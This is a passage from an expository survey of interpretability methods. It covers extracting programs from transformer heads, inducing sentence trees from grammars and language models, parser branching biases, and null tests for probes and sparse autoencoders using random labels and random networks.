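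A wrong program can do more damage than no program, because it passes misleading information to the rest of the model. The second control, which sets a head's contribution to zero, is therefore a stricter test. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than this deletion did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the programs and the deletion had indistinguishable effects on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think most of the first heads replaced in TinyLlama contribute so little that the model can do without them.

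The same problem affects Hayes and colleagues' tests on six question-answering benchmarks. Replacing 30 to 40 per cent of the heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy, and they conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Up to that point, steady accuracy could mean either that the programs explain the heads correctly or that the benchmarks don't require those heads. Each benchmark score also came from only 200 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance.

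The perplexity results are better evidence that some programs capture a useful pattern, but they don't show that the head computes the pattern in the same way. A program can use a grammatical parser to select positions, while the head relies on some other feature that usually selects the same ones. The replacement also keeps the head's own weights for determining what to copy from each position, so the program explains only part of what the head does.

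### A transformer built for extraction

Zhang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by changing the network. Their Discrete Transformer stores separate single-number variables at each position and saves each new result as another variable instead of adding it to the old ones. Each attention head learns to copy one value from one position, and small arithmetic units usually take two variables as inputs. Early in training, the network can mix several options at each choice, but a gradually falling "temperature" forces it to settle on one.

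The extractor then analyzes each part separately. It tests whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each arithmetic unit, it searches for a formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. It assembles the program by working backwards from the output.

The programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Their errors were small on five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS could not handle. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express. That selection and the design of the network make some agreement between network and program inevitable. The results also don't show that ordinary transformers compute in the same way.

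Even in this network, the formulas partly reflect the extractor. For the exclusive or of two bits, it returned a program that simplifies to

x + y − 2xy.

This is a third way to write XOR, after the either-but-not-both and one-alone formulas, and it uses arithmetic instead of logic. The program for AND subtracts 0.49 from one bit, multiplies by 3.28, and divides by the other bit minus 0.52, then makes further adjustments to bring the answer close to 0 or 1. The arithmetic units are small neural networks that never multiply or divide one input by another. With two binary inputs, the formula search has only four cases to match, and many formulas match all four.

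The size of the network and the training penalty also affect the program. A network with four layers, each with four heads and four arithmetic units, produced a 78-line program for adding the last two numbers, because several heads had learned to fetch the same number. Adding a penalty on the output weights during training reduced the program to 22 lines. The longer program may have described its network just as well, since the network contained the same repetition.

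Zhang and colleagues obtained different programs for the same task by changing the network's components. To find the larger of two numbers, x and y, their network normally uses its arithmetic units to compute y plus the amount, if any, by which x exceeds y. When they removed the arithmetic units, the network learned an attention head that copies the larger number, and the extractor returned that method instead.

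In another task, a simulated spring, the usual program computes each position y from the previous two positions and an input x:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two positions, the network learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁.

The second rule follows from substituting the first into itself, so both give the same motion.

In both tasks the extractor returned different programs for networks that behave alike. This test is fairly easy, because a network without arithmetic units can't produce a program that uses them, and a network can't use positions it doesn't receive. It would be harder to distinguish two networks with the same parts and inputs that learned different procedures, as Huang and colleagues' copying network apparently did at two stages of its training.

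## Sentence trees extracted from language models

Researchers also extract trees from language models, to find out whether the models group words into phrases as linguists do. A constituency tree shows the phrases in a sentence and the smaller phrases inside them. With brackets around each phrase, the tree for "John found the cat" is

[John [found [the cat]]].

This tree is right-branching because at every level a single word comes first and everything after it forms one group. English trees tend to branch to the right and Japanese trees to the left. A method biased toward right-branching trees will therefore find many correct English phrases regardless of what the network has learned.

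Researchers score an extracted tree against one that linguists drew by hand, usually from the Penn Treebank. Precision is the share of extracted phrases that are also in the treebank's tree, and recall is the share of the treebank's phrases that the method found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the treebank's tree is [John [found [the cat]]] and a method returns [[John found] [the cat]]. Apart from single words and the whole sentence, each tree contains two phrases, and only [the cat] is in both. Precision and recall are each 50 per cent, so F1 is also 50 per cent.

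### What the shortest grammar gets wrong

Before neural language models, researchers looked for phrases by compressing text. In *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging*, Stolcke and Omohundro start with a grammar that has a separate rule for every sentence, then shorten it with two operations. Chunking names a recurring sequence, much as library learning names a program fragment, and merging combines two categories into one. They search for the grammar with the highest posterior probability, under a prior that favours short grammars. From the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb, the method produces a grammar in which a sentence is either ab or another sentence with an a before it and a b after it.

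The method recovered the intended grammars for eight small languages from an earlier study. That study had used a different trade-off between fit and length, so these grammars don't depend much on the exact trade-off. Results on ordinary text were mixed. One difficulty is agreement, as in "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". Grammars of this kind need separate singular and plural copies of many rules, which can make the correct grammar longer than one with the wrong phrases.

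de Marcken, in *Lexical Heads, Phrase Structure and the Induction of Grammar*, gives a more basic reason, using the phrase "walking on ice". Linguists group "on ice" first, partly because those words can move together. English allows "it is on ice that I walked", but no similar sentence moves "walking on". A simple statistical grammar instead groups words that help predict each other. Let V, P and N be the verb, preposition and noun, H the average number of bits needed to encode a word, and I the number of bits saved by encoding two words together. The two groupings cost

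- walking [on ice]: H(V) + H(P) + H(N) − I(P, N)
- [walking on] ice: H(V) + H(P) + H(N) − I(V, P)

de Marcken expects English verbs and prepositions to predict each other better than prepositions and nouns do. If so, the wrong grouping gives the shorter description. An early program that looked for words in text without spaces made a similar mistake. It proposed the word "edby", because English has so many phrases like "passed by the runner".

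One remedy is to let each phrase pass its main word up the tree, so that the grammar can predict "on" from "walking" even when "on" is inside "on ice". Either grouping then allows both savings, so the wrong tree is no longer preferred, but the right tree only ties with it.

The search can also miss the best grammar. De Marcken trained grammars of this improved kind on 1,000 artificial three-word sentences. In 12 of 20 runs, training ended with a grammar that needed 2.648 bits per word, while the other eight found grammars that needed 2.570. The training procedure first favours rules that appear in many of the possible trees. It rarely moves to a better grammar afterwards, because that can mean changing three rules at once.

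### The same sentences with different trees

Two grammars can give every sentence the same probability and still assign different trees, as de Marcken showed in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996). Suppose half of all sentences are like "she saw", a quarter are like "she saw dogs" and a quarter are like "she saw the dogs". Two grammars produce exactly these proportions if each choice is equally likely:

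- A sentence is a pronoun and a verb phrase. A verb phrase is a verb, with or without a noun phrase. A noun phrase is a noun, with or without a determiner such as "the".
- A sentence is a pronoun followed by either a verb or a Y. A Y is an X and a noun. An X is a verb, with or without a determiner.

The first grammar gives [she [saw [the dogs]]] and the second gives [she [[saw the] dogs]]. The first has 13 symbols, counting both sides of every rule, and the second has 14, so MDL would select the first, which has the usual phrases. But if a rule can have up to four symbols on its right-hand side, there are 12-symbol grammars that group "the dogs", others that group "saw the", and one that lists the three sentence patterns without any phrases.

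More detailed data can favor one grouping over another. English speakers rarely say "a dogs", and a grammar that records which words go together inside a phrase can capture this only if it groups determiners with nouns. But de Marcken warns that if a model has no suitable mechanism for a regularity, another mechanism will account for it instead. A child often hears "eat your peas" and rarely "eat your plate", and a learner that can explain this only through its vocabulary may store "eatyourpeas" as a word.

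de Marcken's earlier experiments include a test on real sentences from the Penn Treebank. A grammar trained with the treebank's brackets had a perplexity of 95.15 on new sentences and a bracketing accuracy of 88.5 per cent. One trained without the brackets predicted the sentences slightly better, with a perplexity of 92.91, but its accuracy was only 72.7 per cent. Even that was well above the baseline of about 50 per cent, and de Marcken attributes the gain to an "uninteresting right-branching rule set".

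### A parser that cannot produce some trees

Neural language models have no list of grammar rules to inspect, so researchers calculate scores from a network's internal values and pass them to a parser, an algorithm that turns the scores into a tree. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) introduced a popular parser that uses one score per word and works from the top down. It splits the sentence just before the word with the highest score, then splits each part in the same way. If the highest-scoring word comes first, the parser separates it from the rest.

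Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, proved that this parser cannot produce every tree. For five words there are 14 binary trees, in which every phrase has two parts, and the parser can produce 13 of them. The missing tree is

[[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]].

The method separates "some trees" from the rest of the sentence only if "grow" has the highest score. "Grow" then also has the highest score in "grow branches leftwards", so the next split separates it from "branches leftwards". No scores can produce the phrase "grow branches" after that first split. As sentences get longer, the method can produce a smaller share of the possible trees. For ten words, it can produce 2,327 of 4,862, just under half.

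The parser is also biased towards some of the trees it can produce. If three words are given random scores, each is equally likely to score highest. The tree is right-branching if the first or second word scores highest, and left-branching if the third does. The parser therefore returns the right-branching tree two thirds of the time, even though the scores contain no information about the sentence.

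Dyer and colleagues applied the parser to an ordinary LSTM and scored each word by how much the network forgot at that point, on the assumption that a network forgets more when a phrase has just ended. They also tried a mirror variant that splits just after the highest-scoring word and so favours left-branching trees. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Scores | Sentences | Original parser | Mirror variant |
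|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM | Up to 10 words | 60.1 | 46.3 |
| Random | Up to 10 words | 37.5 | 31.6 |
| From the LSTM | All lengths | 47.0 | 33.8 |
| Random | All lengths | 19.9 | 16.8 |

The LSTM's scores did much better than random ones with both variants, so they contain some information about phrases. It is hard to tell how much, because the choice of variant changes the result on short sentences by 13.8 points. The parser's directional preference can't explain all of that difference, since the variants differ by only 5.9 points with random scores. A peak in forgetting also has a different meaning in each variant, marking the start of a phrase in one and the end of a phrase in the other.

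A specialised LSTM, whose design encourages it to store information in layers like nested phrases, had scored 47.7 on sentences of all lengths with the original parser. The ordinary LSTM scored 47.0, which suggests that the special design did little to improve the trees.

Search algorithms can have similar biases. In *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing*, Mabona, Rimell and colleagues (2019) studied trees that connect the clauses of a whole document. When they ran an existing search algorithm with a model that scored every option equally, the search still returned mostly left-branching trees. With their trained model, a search without this bias improved accuracy by 6.8 points for unlabelled trees and 2.9 for labelled ones.

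### Reversing English

*On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether an extraction method prefers one branching direction, which works for any parser and network. The researchers reversed the word order of every sentence in their English data, which turns right-branching trees into left-branching ones. They trained one set of networks on English and another on reversed English, then extracted trees from both. A method with no preference for either direction should score about the same on each.

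The networks were BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a position, and GPT-2 and an LSTM, which process text from left to right. The table lists the F1 scores for six complete methods, using Li and colleagues' names for the parsers.

| Network and parser | English | Reversed English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MART | 35.82 | 19.52 | +16.30 |
| GPT-2, MART | 32.39 | 21.99 | +10.40 |
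| BERT, ATTNSPAN | 27.81 | 29.60 | −1.79 |
| GPT-2, ATTNSPAN | 27.90 | 23.49 | +4.41 |
| BERT, DIST | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| GPT-2, DIST | 31.09 | 36.29 | −5.20 |

BERT with MART has the highest score on English and the lowest on reversed English. To find the source of such gaps, Li and colleagues tested each stage separately:

- Parser: They gave it random scores, so the network had no influence.
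- Features: They replaced the network's hidden states or attention weights with random numbers, calculated scores from these as usual, and used DIST to build the trees.
- Network: They used trained networks with hidden states and DIST, which had shown almost no gap in the other two tests.

| Stage tested | Option | English | Reversed English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | MART | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
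| Parser | ATTNSPAN | 21.37 | 21.45 | −0.08 |
| Parser | DIST | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 |
| Features | Hidden states | 18.39 | 18.29 | +0.10 |
| Features | Attention to all words | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 |
| Features | Attention to earlier words only | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 |
| Network | BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| Network | GPT-2 | 23.85 | 26.09 | −2.24 |
| Network | LSTM | 28.72 | 26.22 | +2.50 |
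| None | Random trees | 18.31 | 18.37 | −0.06 |
| None | Always right-branching | 35.82 | 10.40 | +25.42 |

MART is biased toward right-branching trees even without a network. It has the same bias in German, but the gap there is −8.12 because the German treebank's trees branch more to the left. The top-down parser that Dyer and colleagues analysed has a gap of +3.22 on English.

Restricting attention to earlier words also favours right-branching trees, even when the weights are random. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the first words in a sentence have few others to attend to, so their attention weights are larger and the parser splits the sentence there first.

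The ATTNSPAN and DIST parsers passed the test, as did hidden states and attention to all words. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) describes a related study in which Ishii and Miyao examined networks that build trees as part of their own processing. They used English, Japanese and altered versions of both that minimise branching bias. DIORA had little bias, while URNNG and PRPN were biased toward right-branching trees.

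The gaps for GPT-2 and the LSTM may be partly noise. GPT-2 models trained on the same English text from different random seeds differed by up to about 1.50 points, not much less than the gaps of 2.24 and 2.50. The networks' advantage over random trees is clearer. With hidden states and DIST, all three networks scored at least 5.5 points above random trees in both directions, so what they had learned helped to find phrases.

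That advantage is modest. A rule that ignores the network and always returns a right-branching tree scores 35.82 on English, well above all three. BERT with MART gets the same score to two decimal places, so MART may have returned right-branching trees for almost every English sentence. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* points out that this rule reflects a real fact about English, so a method can be useful without beating it. But a score the rule can match is not evidence that the network has learned phrases.

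### Why the gaps do not add up

The random-score test shows that MART alone can produce a large gap, but it does not establish that MART caused exactly 10.70 of the 16.30 points and that BERT and its features caused the remaining 5.60. A parser's preference matters most when the scores contain no information. If BERT's scores had clearly identified the correct phrases, a parser that could produce every tree might have found them in both directions, leaving no gap.

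For GPT-2 with DIST, adding the separate gaps for parser, features and network would have predicted a gap of about +5, but the trained network's gap was −5.20. The complete method did better than GPT-2 with hidden states alone, so it must have used attention, and GPT-2 can attend only to earlier words. With random weights, this kind of attention produced a gap of +7.27. A fuller account would need a crossed design that tests every parser with every kind of feature and network.

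Reversing the text also changes what the networks learn. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) trained transformers on 192 artificial languages that differed only in word order. The transformers generally predicted left-branching languages better. Relative clauses had the largest effect, with perplexity 4 to 7 points lower when the clause came before its noun. Arzt and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the lack of meaning in artificial sentences, and on natural languages they found an advantage for English-like word order as the amount of training text grew. A gap at the network stage may therefore be a real property of the agent, which a researcher would not want to subtract as an extraction error.

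The reversal test also fails to detect preferences that don't depend on direction. When given random scores as input, ATTNSPAN produced trees that were about three points more accurate than random trees on both English and reversed English. Li and colleagues suspect that it tends to produce balanced trees, which remain balanced when reversed. An extractor can therefore have a gap of zero and still produce some correct phrases without using any information from the network.

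### Phrase structure in more recent models

A network designed to group tokens into phrases does not necessarily learn meaningful ones. The Tree Transformer does this grouping with a modified form of attention. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained a large Tree Transformer on ordinary text and found little evidence that its trees were meaningful. The model was at most slightly better than similar transformers at detecting errors that depend on phrase structure.

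In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) extracted trees from behaviour instead of internal scores. They told people and language models that John says "she had" for "She had an idea", and asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". Both people and ChatGPT deleted complete phrases (such as "some orders", but not "orders together") more often than chance. Results were generally similar for GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3.

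Liu and colleagues paired one sentence with many different examples to collect enough deletions to build a whole tree. Suppose people delete "the cat" from "John found the cat" in 53 per cent of trials, "found the cat" in 44 per cent and "John found" in 3 per cent. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two as phrases, so it explains 97 per cent of the deletions. The tree [[John found] [the cat]] explains 56 per cent. The method searches all binary trees for the one that explains the most deletions, so it can return any binary tree and has no built-in preference for left or right branching.

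The best trees explained about 80 per cent of the deletions for both people and ChatGPT. This figure alone is weak evidence, because the search chose each tree to fit those deletions. The trees also matched the treebank better than chance, which is stronger evidence because the search did not use the treebank. The trees were more right-branching for English than for Chinese, as in the treebanks. The extractor was the same for both languages, so this difference must have come from the responses.

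The examples may still have influenced the answers, because each one deleted a complete phrase. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025) suggested trying examples that did not delete a complete phrase. The reviewer also noted that links between individual words explained some of the results at least as well as phrases did. A commenter on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) objected that recognising one phrase is different from representing a whole sentence as a tree. Each deletion reveals only one group of words, and the extractor combines these groups into a tree.

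Liu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on grammatical but nonsensical sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", which it was unlikely to have seen before. It still deleted phrases more often than other strings, although it often refused to answer. They also asked ChatGPT to draw the trees directly. Across sentences, how well these trees matched the treebank correlated only weakly with how well the deletion-based trees did, and the deletion-based trees better explained people's deletions. The tree a researcher gets from a language model can therefore depend on whether they ask for it or infer it from another task.

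Other studies change a model's activations to test parts of sentence structure without extracting a complete tree. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied questions, relative clauses and other constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual position. In "which book did she read", for example, "which book" is the object of "read". Their interventions indicated that language models process these constructions in similar ways. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that interventions had opposite effects depending on whether part of a sentence was a phase, a unit proposed by one theory of grammar. The words stayed the same, so differences in sentence length could not explain the result. These experiments avoid the biases of a tree-building parser,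 but the researchers still choose which structures to look for.

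## Probes and sparse autoencoders tested on random labels and random networks

Random scores showed how much of an extracted tree comes from the parser. Researchers have run similar null tests on two widely used extractors, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe tests for a concept the researcher named in advance, such as "noun", while a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of concepts.

### How a probe can learn the task itself

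To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, researchers run it on sentences that linguists have tagged and record the vector it produces for each word. They then train a probe (a small classifier) to predict the tag from the vector, keeping the language model's weights fixed. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which scores each tag with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and picks the tag with the highest score. Larger probes have one or two layers of hidden units between the vector and the scores.

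If a probe tells nouns from verbs with 97 per cent accuracy on new sentences, the model may have a variable that separates them. But the model's vector may only identify the word, and the grammatical knowledge may be in the probe, which could have learned from its training examples that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can be by memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was assigned "preposition", every "dog" in the text counted as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

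They tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word vectors. The table shows the results for the first recurrent layer as percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

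All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real version and 93.0 per cent on the control.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because the word is easier to identify there. They also tested the probe on an untrained network that kept ELMo's word vectors but had random recurrent weights, where it reached 96.3 per cent accuracy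 with a selectivity of 20.6.

These figures imply that the same linear probe scored 75.7 per cent on the random tags with the untrained network, 71.2 with the first trained layer and 65.2 with the second. So control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that control accuracy fell substantially on a random model with all three of its probing methods. Subtracting control accuracy from accuracy on the real task therefore doesn't isolate the network's contribution.

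### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send the labels. As in the two-part code, Alice has the labels, and both she and Bob have the inputs, which here are the network's vectors. She could send Bob a trained probe followed by corrections, but the probe's weights would take many bits. With an online code she never has to send them. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure, then proceed in blocks:

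- Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any help from a probe. With K possible labels, each takes log₂ K bits.
- Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels. If the probe gives the next correct label probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send it.
- After each block, both retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label given its vector and all earlier blocks),

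where the sum covers every label after the first block.

With 45 tags, each label in the first block takes 5.49 bits. A label takes one bit when the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.5, and 0.04 bits when the probability is 0.97. A probe that learns from a few hundred examples therefore saves bits on nearly all the data. One that learns slowly needs many bits for the early blocks, so two probes can reach the same final accuracy with very different code lengths.

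Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and Hewitt and Liang's control task, with about 950,000 labels. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

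With word vectors alone, the probe was more accurate on the random tags. This is probably because a word such as "walk" has the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, whereas its random tag never changes. The random tags still took many more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

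A second method, which unlike the first counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removed unneeded hidden units from the probe. For ELMo's first recurrent layer, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. The table gives online code lengths in kilobits for five kinds of label.

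| Label | Word vectors alone | First layer, random weights | First layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic role, such as agent | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, the trained layer saves 270 kilobits over the word vectors, and the random layer saves 168, or 62 per cent as much. A random recurrent layer mixes in information about neighbouring words, which seems to be enough for much of this task. For phrase types, the random layer saves only 12 per cent as much as the trained one, so this result is much better evidence of something ELMo learned.

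The code length still depends on the probe that Alice and Bob agree to use. All ten probe designs in Voita and Titov's comparison were networks with one or two hidden layers, so a different kind of probe might rank the representations differently.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is. They took the aim of probing to be measuring how much information a vector R carries about a label T, which is the mutual information

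I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T given R),

where H is the average uncertainty in bits. A probe's average code length per label can't be less than H(T given R), apart from sampling error. Subtracting it from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the information, and a better probe gives a closer limit. On this view, a weak probe only underestimates what the vector contains. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

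"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" acknowledges an awkward consequence of its argument. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so a powerful enough decoder could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would give the same result for any network that preserves its input, including most random ones, so the result would describe the language rather than the network.

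Their experiments with real probes compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors appeared to carry more information about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. In principle they can't carry less than fastText's, since they also identify the word. The probes had too little data to find all the information, so the comparison partly measured how easy the information was to find.

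Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should define and measure ease of extraction. Information can be present without being easy to extract, as in the retina's output.

Choosing the simplest probe doesn't solve the problem either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that the simplest probes did best with a code that only identifies each word. By that standard, such a code would contain more grammar than BERT. They recommend comparing networks over a range of probe complexities and using harder tasks. On parsing complete sentences, models that use context did much better than fixed word vectors. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that MDL results depend on the prior over probes, which a researcher can choose to favour particular probes.

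It is sensible to measure how easily information can be extracted, but the result depends on what extracts it. For the agent's ontology, the relevant measure is how easily the network's own later layers can extract the information, and a probe's learning speed is only a rough proxy for that.

Researchers still use these tests on newer models. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses a control task with random tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes MDL probing and cites evidence that online codes give much tighter estimates than codes that include the weights, although Voita and Titov had found that the two kinds of code agreed.

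### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It has an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train together on a network's activations. For each activation vector x, the encoder computes a weighted sum for every feature in a large dictionary, then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value z by that feature's direction d and adds them up:

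x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + z_m d_m + b,

where b is a constant vector. The original design minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the z values, so a larger λ leads to less activity. Another design, TopK, keeps only the k largest values. BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs, so the number of active features can vary from one input to the next. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

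A sparse autoencoder's design assumes that networks store concepts as directions that add together, that few concepts are active at once, and that one weighted sum is enough to detect each of them. If a network stored the days of the week as positions around a circle, the autoencoder would have to split that circle into several features. TopK also assumes that every token needs the same number of features.

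Even when concepts are directions, the penalty on activity can change which ones the autoencoder finds. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Suppose the network represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the first letter and one for the animal. Using a separate feature for each direction gives a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with an activity of only √2 (about 1.41).

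The penalty therefore favours a separate "lion" feature if the dictionary has room for one. TopK favours it too, because representing "lion" then takes up one of the k places instead of two. The "starts with L" feature could then be inactive for "lion" even though the network's own first-letter variable was active.

### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, then checked how closely its directions matched the original ones.

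The first two columns show how many planted features each design recovered, depending on whether the features were equally common. The last column comes from SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and gives the average similarity between each true feature and its closest match, where 1 is perfect.

| Design | Equally common | Some much rarer | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
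| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.32 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 |

In the second test, TopK recovered several times as many features as the other designs, but all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, so this common measure of quality did not reveal the difference. All four mainly recovered the most common features.

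TopK did best, although it assumes a fixed number of active features and the actual number varied around 20. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit left fewer alternative solutions for training to reach. The other designs, whose assumptions fitted the data at least as well, may therefore have failed because of how training searched for solutions.

The artificial activations may also have had more active features per dimension than real ones do. They had one for every five dimensions, while the main tests on a language model, described below, allowed one for every 14. The recovery rates may not carry over to language models, but they show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while finding very few of the right features.

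### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A network with random weights has no learned concepts to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- The normal trained model.
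- The model as it was before any training.
- The trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size.
- The same, but with the original word vectors left in place.
- A noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, even if the same token had appeared before.

They scored the features automatically. A language model received text that activated a feature and generated an explanation, such as "words for size". The scoring model then received the explanation and text with certain tokens marked, and predicted whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

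For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks in an earlier study.

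The random networks' high scores probably come from features that respond to particular tokens. One feature was active for "tasks", another for "small" and another for "Stark". A token enters the network with the same vector each time, and random layers preserve much of that information, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the token. Such a feature is easy to explain, so it gets a high score. When the noise control removes the consistent vectors, the scores fall.

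These features accurately describe the random networks, whose activations encode each token's identity. The clusters in Kolen's untrained recurrent network also accurately described that network. In both cases the structure came from the input, so finding it is not evidence of learning.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues kept the extractor the same and randomised the network. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, training autoencoders with random parts on ordinary language models. They used three baselines:

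- Random directions: the decoder's directions never change, but the encoder learns.
- Nearly random directions: the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Random activation patterns: the encoder's weights never change, but its thresholds and the decoder learn.

They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on three tests. On automatic interpretability, a baseline scores 0.87 and the trained autoencoder 0.90, although the main text gives 0.88 for the baseline. On probing, which tests how well a single feature predicts a concept such as a person's profession, the baseline scores 0.69 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. The goal of the editing test is to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. On this test, the baseline scores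 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72.

No single baseline achieved all three results. The table gives the scores for BatchTopK on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

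In 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

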